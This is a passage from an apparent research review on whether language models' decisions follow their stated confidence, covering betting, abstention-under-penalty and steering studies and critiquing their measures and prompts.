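The drawback is that a failure now has more possible causes. The model may not act on its stated probability, it may get the arithmetic wrong, or it may optimize for something other than the points in the prompt.

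### Bets against a crowd of forecasters

Pal and colleagues had their seven models bet on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended, and each had at least 100 forecasters. Each model first gave its own probability for the event. The researchers later showed it a market probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and required it to bet on Yes or No.

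If the market price of Yes is m, a bet of x dollars on Yes earns x(1 − m)/m when it wins and costs x when it loses. A model that gives the event a probability of p can expect to gain

$$p\,x\,\frac{1-m}{m} - (1-p)\,x = x\,\frac{p-m}{m}.$$

So the model should bet on Yes if its probability p is above the price m, and on No if it is below. How much it should bet depends on the utility function, which the prompt also specified. With linear utility, only the average winnings matter, so the model should stake everything. With logarithmic utility, which gives large losses extra weight, the best stake on Yes is the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money, a rule known as the Kelly criterion.

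One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market probability was 45.4%. With logarithmic utility, a model should bet $18.30 on Yes if its probability is 55.4%, or $33.90 on No if its probability is 30%.

Every model bet on the side its belief favoured at most 79% of the time, whichever utility function and confidence measure were used. Several strong models, including the GPT models, bet against their beliefs more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal than if they had never bet. In the revenue example, the ideal bet for a model that puts the probability of Yes at 30% is $33.90 on No. A model that bets $18.30 on Yes instead is $52.20 away from that ideal, while a model that doesn't bet is $33.90 away.

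Bad arithmetic doesn't explain this for the stronger models. Pal and colleagues also had each model bet on a fair coin when the market price of heads was 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made exactly the right bet every time, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. They did so even though one of the worked examples in the prompt was wrong. For a trader who put the probability at 15% when the market price was 25%, the example gave a bet of $13.30 on No, but the Kelly criterion gives $40.

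### Whether the market price changed the models' minds

The betting prompt mentioned the market, which the question about belief had left out. A sensible forecaster who learns what a hundred other people think will usually move towards their view. The betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate before betting, so the model may have based its bet on a new estimate instead of the recorded one.

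Pal and colleagues write that they stressed to the models that the market was fair and free of arbitrage, but the prompt they print describes the market as "inefficient" and possibly not reflecting the true odds. The difference matters because a model that took the prices to be the true chances would expect to gain nothing from either side of the bet. Since it still had to bet, its choice would be arbitrary and would match its earlier belief about half the time.

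But moving towards the crowd can't explain bets on the wrong side. Suppose a model believes 30%, sees the market's 45.4% and revises its estimate to 40%. It should still bet on No, but only about $11.90. That is $22 less than its first belief called for, but closer to that amount than not betting. So a model that only compromised with the crowd would have stayed on the same side and done better than one that never bet.

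Random variation between conversations could explain some of the mismatches. Suppose a model's estimates vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly the spread that Yamin and colleagues found in repeated reports. If the model's average estimate is 5 points from the price, two separate estimates fall on the same side of the price 57% of the time. This rises to about 80% when the average is 12 points away and 96% when it is 20 points away. The highest match rate, 79%, could therefore come from a model that always bets according to its current estimate.

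But this kind of noise can't lower agreement below 50%, because two independent readings of the same belief agree at least half the time. The models' bets weren't erratic either, since each model's choices of side under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 85% to 90%. So something must have pushed the GPT models' bets consistently away from their recorded beliefs.

One possible cause is the worked example in the betting prompt, which shows a trader betting on Yes. A model that tended to copy it would bet on Yes too often, contradicting its own forecast whenever that forecast was below the market's. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by changing the example to a bet on No. It would also be worth comparing each model's bets with the new estimates it formed after seeing the price. If they fit, the model acts on its beliefs within a conversation, and the problem is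 that those beliefs change between conversations.

Pal and colleagues also report that better-calibrated models tended to bet less in line with their beliefs. This holds only when confidence is measured from next-token probabilities, where the correlations are −0.46 and −0.25. With stated probabilities, the correlations are positive, at 0.25 and 0.11. All four are weak evidence, because a rank correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

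### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models take more care when mistakes cost more. In their framework, RiskEval, a model can answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, answering has an expected value of

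$$c - (1-c)\lambda,$$

which is at least zero when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is the same kind of decision threshold as in the kidney example, because answering is a bet that wins one point or loses λ. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 90.9%. A model that is 85% confident would score 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. With a penalty of 1, it would average 0.70 points, so it should answer.

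Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. They used three sets of questions, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The models almost never abstained, even at penalties where, given their stated confidence, they should have abstained on most questions. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so they weren't raising it to justify answering.

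The main measure is policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model's decision to answer or abstain agrees with the threshold rule applied to its stated confidence. The table gives results for some of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which puts scores at different penalties on one scale.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied afterwards |
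|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues replaced each model's decision with one made by a simple program, which compared the model's stated confidence with the threshold. This raised all ten models' scores by 0.31 to 0.69.

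That gain is weaker evidence for the stated confidence than it looks, because the program did well mainly by abstaining often. Always abstaining would have scored zero, which is better than any model scored on this exam even with the rule. The models' confidence on these questions was very poorly calibrated. GPT-4.1 mini gave an average confidence of 91%, but judging by its calibration error, only about 7% of its answers were right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rule beat always abstaining for three of the ten models at high penalties, by less than 0.01 each time.

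### What policy consistency measures

A model that never abstains agrees with the rule exactly when its stated confidence is above the threshold, so its policy consistency is the share of questions on which it states very high confidence. It could raise its score by claiming to be 99% sure of every answer, without changing any decision. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over GPT-5 nano may therefore reflect how often it states very high confidence rather than how it decides.

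The measure also treats near misses and serious errors alike. A model that answers with 90% confidence at a penalty of 10 is less than one percentage point below the threshold but still counts as inconsistent. Wang and colleagues also report normalized regret, which is the distance between the confidence and the threshold when the decision is wrong and zero when it is right. In the earlier example, the normalized regret is 0.909 − 0.85 = 0.059, and multiplying it by 1 + λ gives the 0.65 points lost.

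GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano have similar policy consistency, but average normalized regret is 0.059 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.368 for GPT-5 nano. When they broke the rule, GPT-4.1 mini's confidence was typically about 7 points from the threshold, while GPT-5 nano's was about 46 points away. GPT-5 nano would state roughly 50% confidence and still answer when the penalty required near certainty.

On easy questions, a model can score better by breaking the rule. GPT-5 nano nearly always got the school mathematics problems in GSM8K right, but its average stated confidence was only 81%. Its policy consistency at high penalties was 0.021, yet following its stated confidence would have lowered its score slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002. A user who saw only the policy consistency would think the model reckless, but the problem was mainly that it understated its confidence.

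The wording of the prompt may also have encouraged answers. It explained that abstaining scored zero, but then told the model to give its best answer and then state its confidence. A model that followed these instructions had already answered before it stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to use the confidence in deciding whether to abstain, and it made almost no difference. However, the prompt still included the instruction to give a best answer, which conflicted with the new one.

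### One threshold in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder avoid the problem of abstention because the models they test always choose between two ordinary options, such as screening a patient or not. They word the instruction for each of four thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%, in three matched ways: as a probability, as how much worse one error is than the other, and as a bet.

They then estimated the belief at which each model actually switched. On the logistic curve fitted to each question, with intercept α and slope β, the model acts half the time at a belief of

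$$z^* = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha/\beta}}.$$

For example, if a model's curve for the 4:1 bet had α = 1.7 and β = 2, the model would accept the bet half the time when its belief was 30%, although the bet is worth taking above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder plot these fitted thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models also switched at different points depending on the wording, and often required a higher probability to take a bet than to act on equivalent costs. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

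Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether demanding more before a bet is irrational, since risk aversion could explain it. Comparing the three wordings can help separate such explanations. The table shows the thresholds a tester would find for the bets under each of three possible faults.

| Points won if right, for one lost if wrong | Correct threshold | Losses count double | Reports are half the real belief | Payoffs ignored, acts at 50% |
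|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 33.3% | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 18.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 19 | 5% | 9.5% | 2.5% | 50% |

A loss-averse model should show the third column's pattern only when it bets. In the cost wording, false alarms and missed cases are both losses, so doubling every loss wouldn't change their ratio. A model that halves the probabilities it reports should show the fourth column's pattern in all three wordings. If a model goes wrong with costs and bets but succeeds when told the threshold outright, its arithmetic is probably at fault. The higher thresholds for bets look more like loss aversion than misreporting, but without the size of the gap at all four odds, we can't tell whether doubling the losses, or multiplying them by any other single number, would fit.

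GPT-5.6 Terra's result is good evidence that the model acts on roughly the probabilities it states. The fitted thresholds are on the scale of those stated probabilities. If the model had acted on much higher or lower probabilities, the fitted thresholds would have differed from the instructed ones, unless it also distorted the instructions by just enough to cancel the difference.

### Tests on newer models

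Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or inexpensive models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran a similar test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a scoring rule to each of 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. The rule gave partial credit for abstaining and included the resulting threshold for answering. For example, a model offered 75% credit should answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

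All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the penalty in the prompt also improved their scores. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have done better by always abstaining.

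Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence. If so, the models may have followed the rule using bad probabilities. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer should give it at a penalty of 9, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time. The experiment didn't record the models' confidence, so it can't show whether they had bad probabilities or failed to act on good ones.

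Smaller models respond much less to the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the same kind of scoring rule to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

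Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain about 5.5 points less. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a stricter one. No fixed level of confidence can justify both choices, so this check doesn't need a stated probability. The share of questions affected averaged 13.5% and reached 40% in one version of OLMo 3. Moon notes that the stated threshold might have changed a model's confidence, and that noise in the decisions could add more reversals.

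*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B's decisions to answer depended on both its confidence and the threshold in its instructions, but too little on its confidence. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. If the threshold rose from 50% to 70%, the model's confidence would have to rise by about 30 points, not 20, for it to be just as likely to answer. With no threshold in the prompt, it answered more than half the time whenever its confidence was above 38.6%.

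Newer models can still respond weakly to a probability, even when the tester supplies it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether to inspect optional evidence before deploying a system. They inspected much more often when a possible problem was severe and less often when inspection was expensive. But raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Yet the models' written explanations relied mostly on expected value.

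That response may be large enough. If an inspection would prevent all the damage, it is worth making when the probability of damage times its size exceeds the cost of inspecting. With damage of 100 units and a cost of 5, the threshold is 5%, so a model should inspect at both 10% and 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected nearly every time, so its rate had little room to rise. A fair test of whether probability affects the choice would use costs and damages that put the threshold between the two probabilities.

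### Why the results differ

The table sets the main findings side by side.

| Study | What was uncertain | What the prompt stated | How the models responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Future events | A market price and a utility function | Bet on the side their belief favoured at most 79% of the time |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the model's answer was right | The penalty for a mistake | Hardly ever abstained |
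| Smolin and Wilder | A patient, a player or an experiment | A threshold, costs or a bet | The strongest model came close to the right threshold |
| Kalai and colleagues | Whether the model's answer was right | A threshold and credit for abstaining | Abstained more as the threshold rose, but too little to profit |
| Moon | Whether the model's answer was right | A threshold and credit for abstaining | Small models hardly responded to the threshold |
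| Tafveez | Whether a system had a problem | A probability, a severity and a cost | Responded strongly to severity and cost, weakly to probability |

Model capability explains part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder gave every model the same prompts, and the more capable models followed them better. Pal and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. But capability may not explain all of it. Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever abstained in Wang and colleagues' experiment, while Gemini 3 Pro, from the same generation, abstained more as the threshold rose in Kalai and colleagues'. The smaller model may be worse at this, or the prompts may matter, since Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold and Wang and colleagues left the model to derive it from the penalty. Moon gave small models the same wording as Kalai and colleagues, and for them a stated threshold was clearly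 not enough.

The size of the stakes doesn't explain the difference between the studies. A penalty of 19 requires at least 95% confidence that an answer is right, or at most a 5% chance of a mistake. Smolin and Wilder's lowest threshold is just as extreme, at the other end of the scale.

Models also seem to make worse decisions when the decision concerns their own answer to a question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never beat refusing. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When the researchers replaced the question with a blind choice among four boxes under the same scoring, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently work out that the gamble wasn't worth taking,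 but often didn't when they also had a question to answer.

Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate prompts, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence and weighed the expected values, in that order. When a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight, GPT-4o's score on GPQA improved from −3.21 to −0.05. With the same three steps in a single prompt, it scored −3.29. When the penalty for mistakes was small, however, the separate prompts made the models refuse questions worth attempting.

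Moon found a similar pattern with smaller models after removing the need to estimate confidence. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the average was 0.037. When the prompt contained the same numbers but no question to answer, the average rose to 0.182, and the versions of Tulu 3 scored between 0.30 and 0.51. So including a question can interfere with a model's comparison of two numbers already in the prompt.

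A habit of answering learned in training would help explain this. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Developers who use such scores to choose among models and training methods will tend to favour models that guess, and a prompt that mentions penalties then has to overcome the model's tendency to guess.

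A habit of answering explains why models abstain so rarely, but not why they respond so little to the stakes. Adding one line made the models Moon tested abstain on nearly everything, yet they still ignored the threshold. The models Wu and colleagues tested still refused some questions when a wrong answer carried no penalty and refusing could only lose points. The habit also can't explain the bets in Pal and colleagues' study, where the models had to pick a side every time.

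Training a model to follow thresholds has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% and 31% at a threshold of 50%, though it should have answered fewer at the stricter threshold. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But both versions had learned when to abstain only under one particular wording, and adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 75% raised the share of questions they answered to about 93%.

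A tester could separate the effect of answering from the effect of capability by using one model and one set of patients. The model would first say whether a patient has kidney disease. In one copy of the conversation, it would then choose between submitting that diagnosis and abstaining, with a stated penalty for a mistake. In another, it would choose whether to bet, with the same payoffs, that the diagnosis is right. An expected-value maximizer would make the same choice in both. DeepSeek V3.2 would be a good candidate because Wang et al. and Smolin and Wilder have both tested it.

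### When to take the decision away from the model

If a model states useful probabilities but doesn't act on them, a developer can ask the model for a probability and use a short program to make the decision. The program will apply the threshold exactly, but its decisions will only be as good as the probabilities.

Moon tested this with P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "correct" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Raw values were too unreliable, so Moon first recalibrated them using questions with known answers. The program answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The models themselves, with the added line about abstaining, answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. At 50%, the program scored clearly better than the models, by 0.067 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of.

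The advantage depended on recalibrating with questions similar to those the program would face. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the program answered too often. At a threshold of 75%, it did worse than always abstaining, and 0.071 worse than the models' own decisions. A hospital using such a program would need to recalibrate it on its own patients, and again whenever the mix of patients changed.

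### People and their stated beliefs

Economists run a similar test on people playing games against each other. A player states how likely the opponent is to make each move, then chooses a move. The experimenter, who sets the payoffs, checks whether that move was the best reply to the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues cite an early experiment that collected beliefs this way, published by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter in 2002.

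Suppose a player thinks there is a 40% chance that the opponent will go left. Moving up pays $3 if the opponent goes left and nothing otherwise, while moving down always pays $1. Given that belief, moving up pays $1.20 on average, so a player who moves down hasn't acted on the stated belief. People do act inconsistently with their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder mention this inconsistency among the faults that humans share with language models, and argue that it shouldn't by itself rule out describing either as having beliefs.

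The raw success rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a player who moves at random makes the best reply half the time in a game with two moves and a third of the time in a game with three. The 79% that Pal and colleagues report for two-sided bets is 58% of the way from chance to a perfect score. In a game with three moves, it would be 69% of the way. The size of the mistake also matters. The player who moves down gives up only 20 cents on average, and even a slight dislike of risk would justify that choice. By contrast, when GPT-5 nano answered at high penalties, its stated confidence was typically 46 points below the threshold.

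## Finding which confidence signal drives the choice

Suppose a tester asks a model for a patient's chance of kidney disease in one conversation and for advice about testing in another. The model reports a 15% chance and advises against the test when the threshold is 20%, and it is just as consistent about hundreds of other patients. The stated number can't have caused the advice, because it wasn't in the conversation where the model gave the advice. At most, the same internal estimate produced both. The advice might also have come from something that tends to rise and fall with that estimate, such as a general inclination to order tests.

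To find which confidence signal drives a model's choice, a tester can compare the model's stated probability with other signals of its confidence and, where possible, change one of them to see whether the choice changes. Two of these other signals are the network's token probabilities and its activations. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. It computes those probabilities from activations, which are long lists of numbers produced by each layer of the network.

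| Signal | How a tester gets it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Asks the model | Ordinary access |
| Token probability | Reads the probability of each possible answer | A service that reveals token probabilities |
| Activation pattern | Records the network's activations and looks for a pattern | The model's weights |
| Action-derived belief | Works back from the model's choices | Many choices |

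### What steering shows about cause

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares the first three signals in a four-phase experiment. In the first phase, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the token probability of the option it chose. These raw probabilities were far too extreme, so the researchers recalibrated them on another 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o, this turned odds of 1,000 to 1 between two options into about 5 to 1. In a separate prompt, each model rated its confidence in its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

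The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence from the first phase predicted when it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily an online search found relevant text. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o switched from abstaining to answering at about 77% confidence. That figure is uncertain because their published curve for confidence alone crosses 50% abstention at 56% confidence.

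The results so far show only that confidence predicts abstaining. An obscure question might lower a model's confidence and, for some unrelated reason, also make it abstain. The third phase tested for this by steering Gemma, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it runs, as Pal and colleagues did in their test of whether models defend their answers. The researchers picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with a wide margin over abstaining and 25 with a narrow one. The pattern was the average activations on the wide-margin questions minus the average on the narrow-margin ones. Adding it should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so.

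Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The questions were the same each time, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour. General damage to the network probably doesn't explain the results, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects.

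It is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in the answer. The two groups of questions differed in the probability of the chosen option (64% versus 29%) and in the probability of abstaining (12% versus 27%). The pattern could therefore represent a tendency to answer, whether or not the answer seems right. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between abstaining and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how confidence led to a choice. But Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so moving probability between abstaining and answering is nearly the same as changing the choice. The 67% is therefore weak evidence that confidence was responsible.

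The researchers tracked abstention and token probabilities while steering Gemma, but not its stated confidence, so we can't tell whether steering it to abstain would also have lowered its rating of its own answer.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain below a given level of confidence. All four models used both the threshold and their confidence, but weighted them differently. Gemma gave its confidence too little weight, as described earlier. GPT-4o gave it too much, so that a one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold. GPT-4o was also very cautious, abstaining half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%.

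This phase also shows why a tester should measure confidence before offering the choice. GPT-4o's abstentions had a correlation of −0.69 with its first-phase confidence and 0.63 with the threshold. When confidence was measured during the fourth phase instead, the correlations were −0.91 with confidence and 0.11 with the threshold. By then the token probabilities already reflected the decision, so their strong correlation with it does little to explain it.

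In all four models, the stated rating and the token probability each helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. The correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and once those activations were known, neither measure helped to predict the other. The two measures therefore seem to reflect different parts of a richer internal state.

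### Stated confidence follows the coming decision

If a stated rating adds information beyond the token probability, that information might reflect whether the answer is right or how inclined the model is to stand by it. Kumaran (2026) tested these two possibilities in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

In the first phase, a model answers a question without being told that a decision will follow. In a separate prompt, it then sees its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, on the ten-step scale or from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model sees its answer again and must send it to an imaginary user or abstain. Kumaran measured how well each confidence signal ranked right answers above wrong ones, and answers the model sent above those it withheld. Both scores are concordances, so a signal that ranked answers at random would score 0.5.

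The table covers four models that answered two sets of questions without reasoning first. The last column gives the median and range of the second score minus the first.

| Signal | Ranking right above wrong | Advantage in ranking kept above withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 (−0.06 to +0.14) |
| Ten-step rating | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 (+0.05 to +0.26) |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 (−0.05 to +0.25) |

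The token probability predicted the decision about as well as it predicted the truth. The stated probability predicted the decision clearly better than it predicted the truth. This fits with the RiskEval finding that models hardly ever abstain, because concordance depends on which answers a model withholds, not how many.

If stated confidence predicts a model's decisions better than it predicts which answers are right, that advantage doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the other half, and it withholds every answer at 60% and gives the rest. Its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, for a score of 1. The score for ranking right answers above wrong ones is only 0.70, because many answers at 60% are right and a few at 90% are wrong. The advantage is 0.30, even though the model acts on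 the confidence it reports.

Kumaran therefore used a linear fit to remove the part of each signal that the other could predict. The remainder of the ten-step rating still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, at 0.49. The remainder of the token probability predicted both, with median scores of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness. The rating seems to contain information related to whether the model stands by its answer but not to whether the answer is right.

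The design may exaggerate this difference. The rating and the decision both come from prompts that show the model its earlier answer, while the token probability comes from when the model first answered. The rating and decision may match partly because the model reread its answer before giving each one. A fairer comparison would show the model its answer again, ask whether it is correct, and record the token probabilities for "yes" and "no".

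The pattern also appeared in four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Their stated ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 0.16. Token probabilities were a poorer guide for these models. Where both signals were available, the rating separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of seven cases. Reasoning often resolves a model's uncertainty before it writes the answer, so the token probabilities at that point may show little of it.

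Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's activations, recorded just after the model answered and before any mention of abstaining. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with a score of 0.94. Another, trained to predict whether the answer was right, scored 0.66. The scores were 0.68 and 0.53 with activations from the end of the question, before the model answered. So most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had answered.

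Kumaran then built one steering pattern from answers with high and low stated ratings and another from answers with high and low token probabilities. Kumaran removed what the two patterns had in common and steered the model with each remainder while it decided whether to abstain. Steering towards a low rating made the model abstain more. Steering towards a high rating had less effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The pattern specific to token probabilities also changed the decision, so the decision doesn't depend on either signal alone. Unlike the pattern in the steering study, these patterns came from prompts that didn't mention abstaining, so they are less likely to represent the choice itself. Kumaran concludes that the stated rating and the decision share an internal cause, not that the rating causes the decision.

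### What this means for decision-sufficiency

A report that tracks the decision more closely than it tracks the truth can still pass the sufficiency test, because the choice adds little information once the report is known. Suppose a model states an 80% risk for every patient whose surname begins with A to M and recommends the kidney test, but states 20% for everyone else and advises against it. Anyone who knows the report already knows the choice, so the model satisfies sufficiency. It also satisfies monotonicity. But its reports only restate choices that have nothing to do with kidneys. A calibration check would reveal the problem, because patients in both groups would be ill equally often.

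Kumaran's results suggest that stated confidence would fail the test slightly in models that don't reason first. Among answers with similar ratings, those with higher token probabilities were right more often, and the models withheld them less often. An observer who knows the rating should therefore predict correctness better after also learning the model's decision, though probably only a little better. I estimate that learning the decision would cut the observer's squared error by about 0.6%. This estimate assumes that the two median scores describe one model that is right half the time and abstains half the time, that the token probability is the only link between decision and correctness, and that the signals follow bell curves. Kumaran's data contain the report, choice and outcome for every question, so a direct test would be easy.

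The token probability might do better. Once it is known, the stated rating still helps predict the decision but adds almost no information about correctness. A choice that depends on the token probability plus an inclination unrelated to the truth doesn't violate sufficiency, because the inclination acts like random noise. The token probability is therefore a better candidate for the belief behind these models' choices, even though the stated rating can predict those choices better.

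All of this concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. A model may tend to stand by an answer it has just given, but it has no earlier answer to stand by when it estimates a patient's risk. Nobody has yet shown that a stated 15% risk of kidney disease similarly reflects an inclination towards or against testing.

### Asking a model to predict its own choices

Models can be bad at predicting their own choices. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o play a shopper choosing between Pampers and Huggies diapers. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents. The model chose 1,000 times at each Pampers price.

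GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when they cost less than Huggies, and about half the time at 34 cents. In a parallel experiment, Sun and Zhang asked the model for the percentage chance that it would buy each brand. Its answers for Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% across the whole range of prices. Those figures alone would suggest that price hardly affected its choices.

Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be unable to put its choice probabilities into words, much as people can't say exactly how strong their preferences are. It may also have answered for shoppers in general. In either case, the result doesn't show that stated probabilities of events fail to explain choices, because the price of diapers wasn't uncertain and the model was predicting its own behaviour rather than estimating whether a patient is ill.

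Sun and Zhang's "model belief" is also a choice probability, not a belief about an event. It is the probability the model gives each brand at the point in its reply where it names one. They prove that averaging this probability over many replies gives the frequency with which the model chooses each brand. Given the reply so far, the chance that the next word names Pampers is the token probability of Pampers, rescaled so that the options add up to one. Averaging this chance over all the ways a reply can begin gives the overall frequency.

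The token probability of an action therefore doesn't explain the action, but it is very useful for measuring how often the model chooses it. In the diaper experiment, token probabilities varied much less between runs than choices did, so using them took about one twenty-fourth as many runs as counting choices for the same accuracy. With the newer GPT-5.2, it took about one-sixth as many. The proof applies only when the model samples each token in proportion to its probability. Forcing a one-word reply makes the relevant token easier to find, but it also made GPT-4o's choices switch more sharply as the price rose.

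### Beliefs worked back from a series of experiments

A tester who has only a record of a model's actions can try to infer what the model believed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, compared beliefs inferred this way with those expressed in the models' reasoning. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to find, for example, the best ingredients for a chemical reaction, and they saw the results of each batch before choosing the next.

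The researchers inferred beliefs from how often each option appeared in a batch. If an ingredient has n options and a model chooses b experiments, an option that appears k times gets a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+b}.$$

With four solvents and five experiments, a solvent that appears in three of them gets 4/9, or 44%. Adding one to each count keeps an unused option from getting zero. This has a larger effect when there are many options. With 20 amino acids and ten experiments, an amino acid that appears in all ten still gets only 11/30, or 37%.

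A second model, GPT-5-mini, estimated the stated beliefs by reading each model's written reasoning and judging how likely that model thought each option was to belong to the best combination. The models weren't asked for numbers themselves. Across 13,484 passages of reasoning, the two sets of beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 and a rank correlation of 0.55.

Some of this agreement is probably artificial, because the reasoning often named the final choices and GPT-5-mini could read them there. But it wasn't simply copying them, since in 35% of batches an option it gave the highest probability wasn't among the chosen experiments. As in Kumaran's experiments, the stated beliefs predicted actions better than they predicted the truth, scoring only about 0.6 at telling strong options from weak ones. That is less surprising here, because a model that has seen a few dozen results can't know which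 of thousands of combinations is best.

Actions are also ambiguous evidence of belief when a model can learn from them. A chemist might use a solvent because it seems the best, or because nobody has tried it. The formula treats both choices as evidence that the chemist thinks the solvent is the best. Akke and colleagues found that models chose roughly 85% of the options that their reasoning described as promising and roughly 75% of those it described as worth exploring. From the choices alone, it would be hard to tell whether a model considered an option promising or worth exploring. The kidney and Werewolf prompts avoid this problem because no further decision follows.

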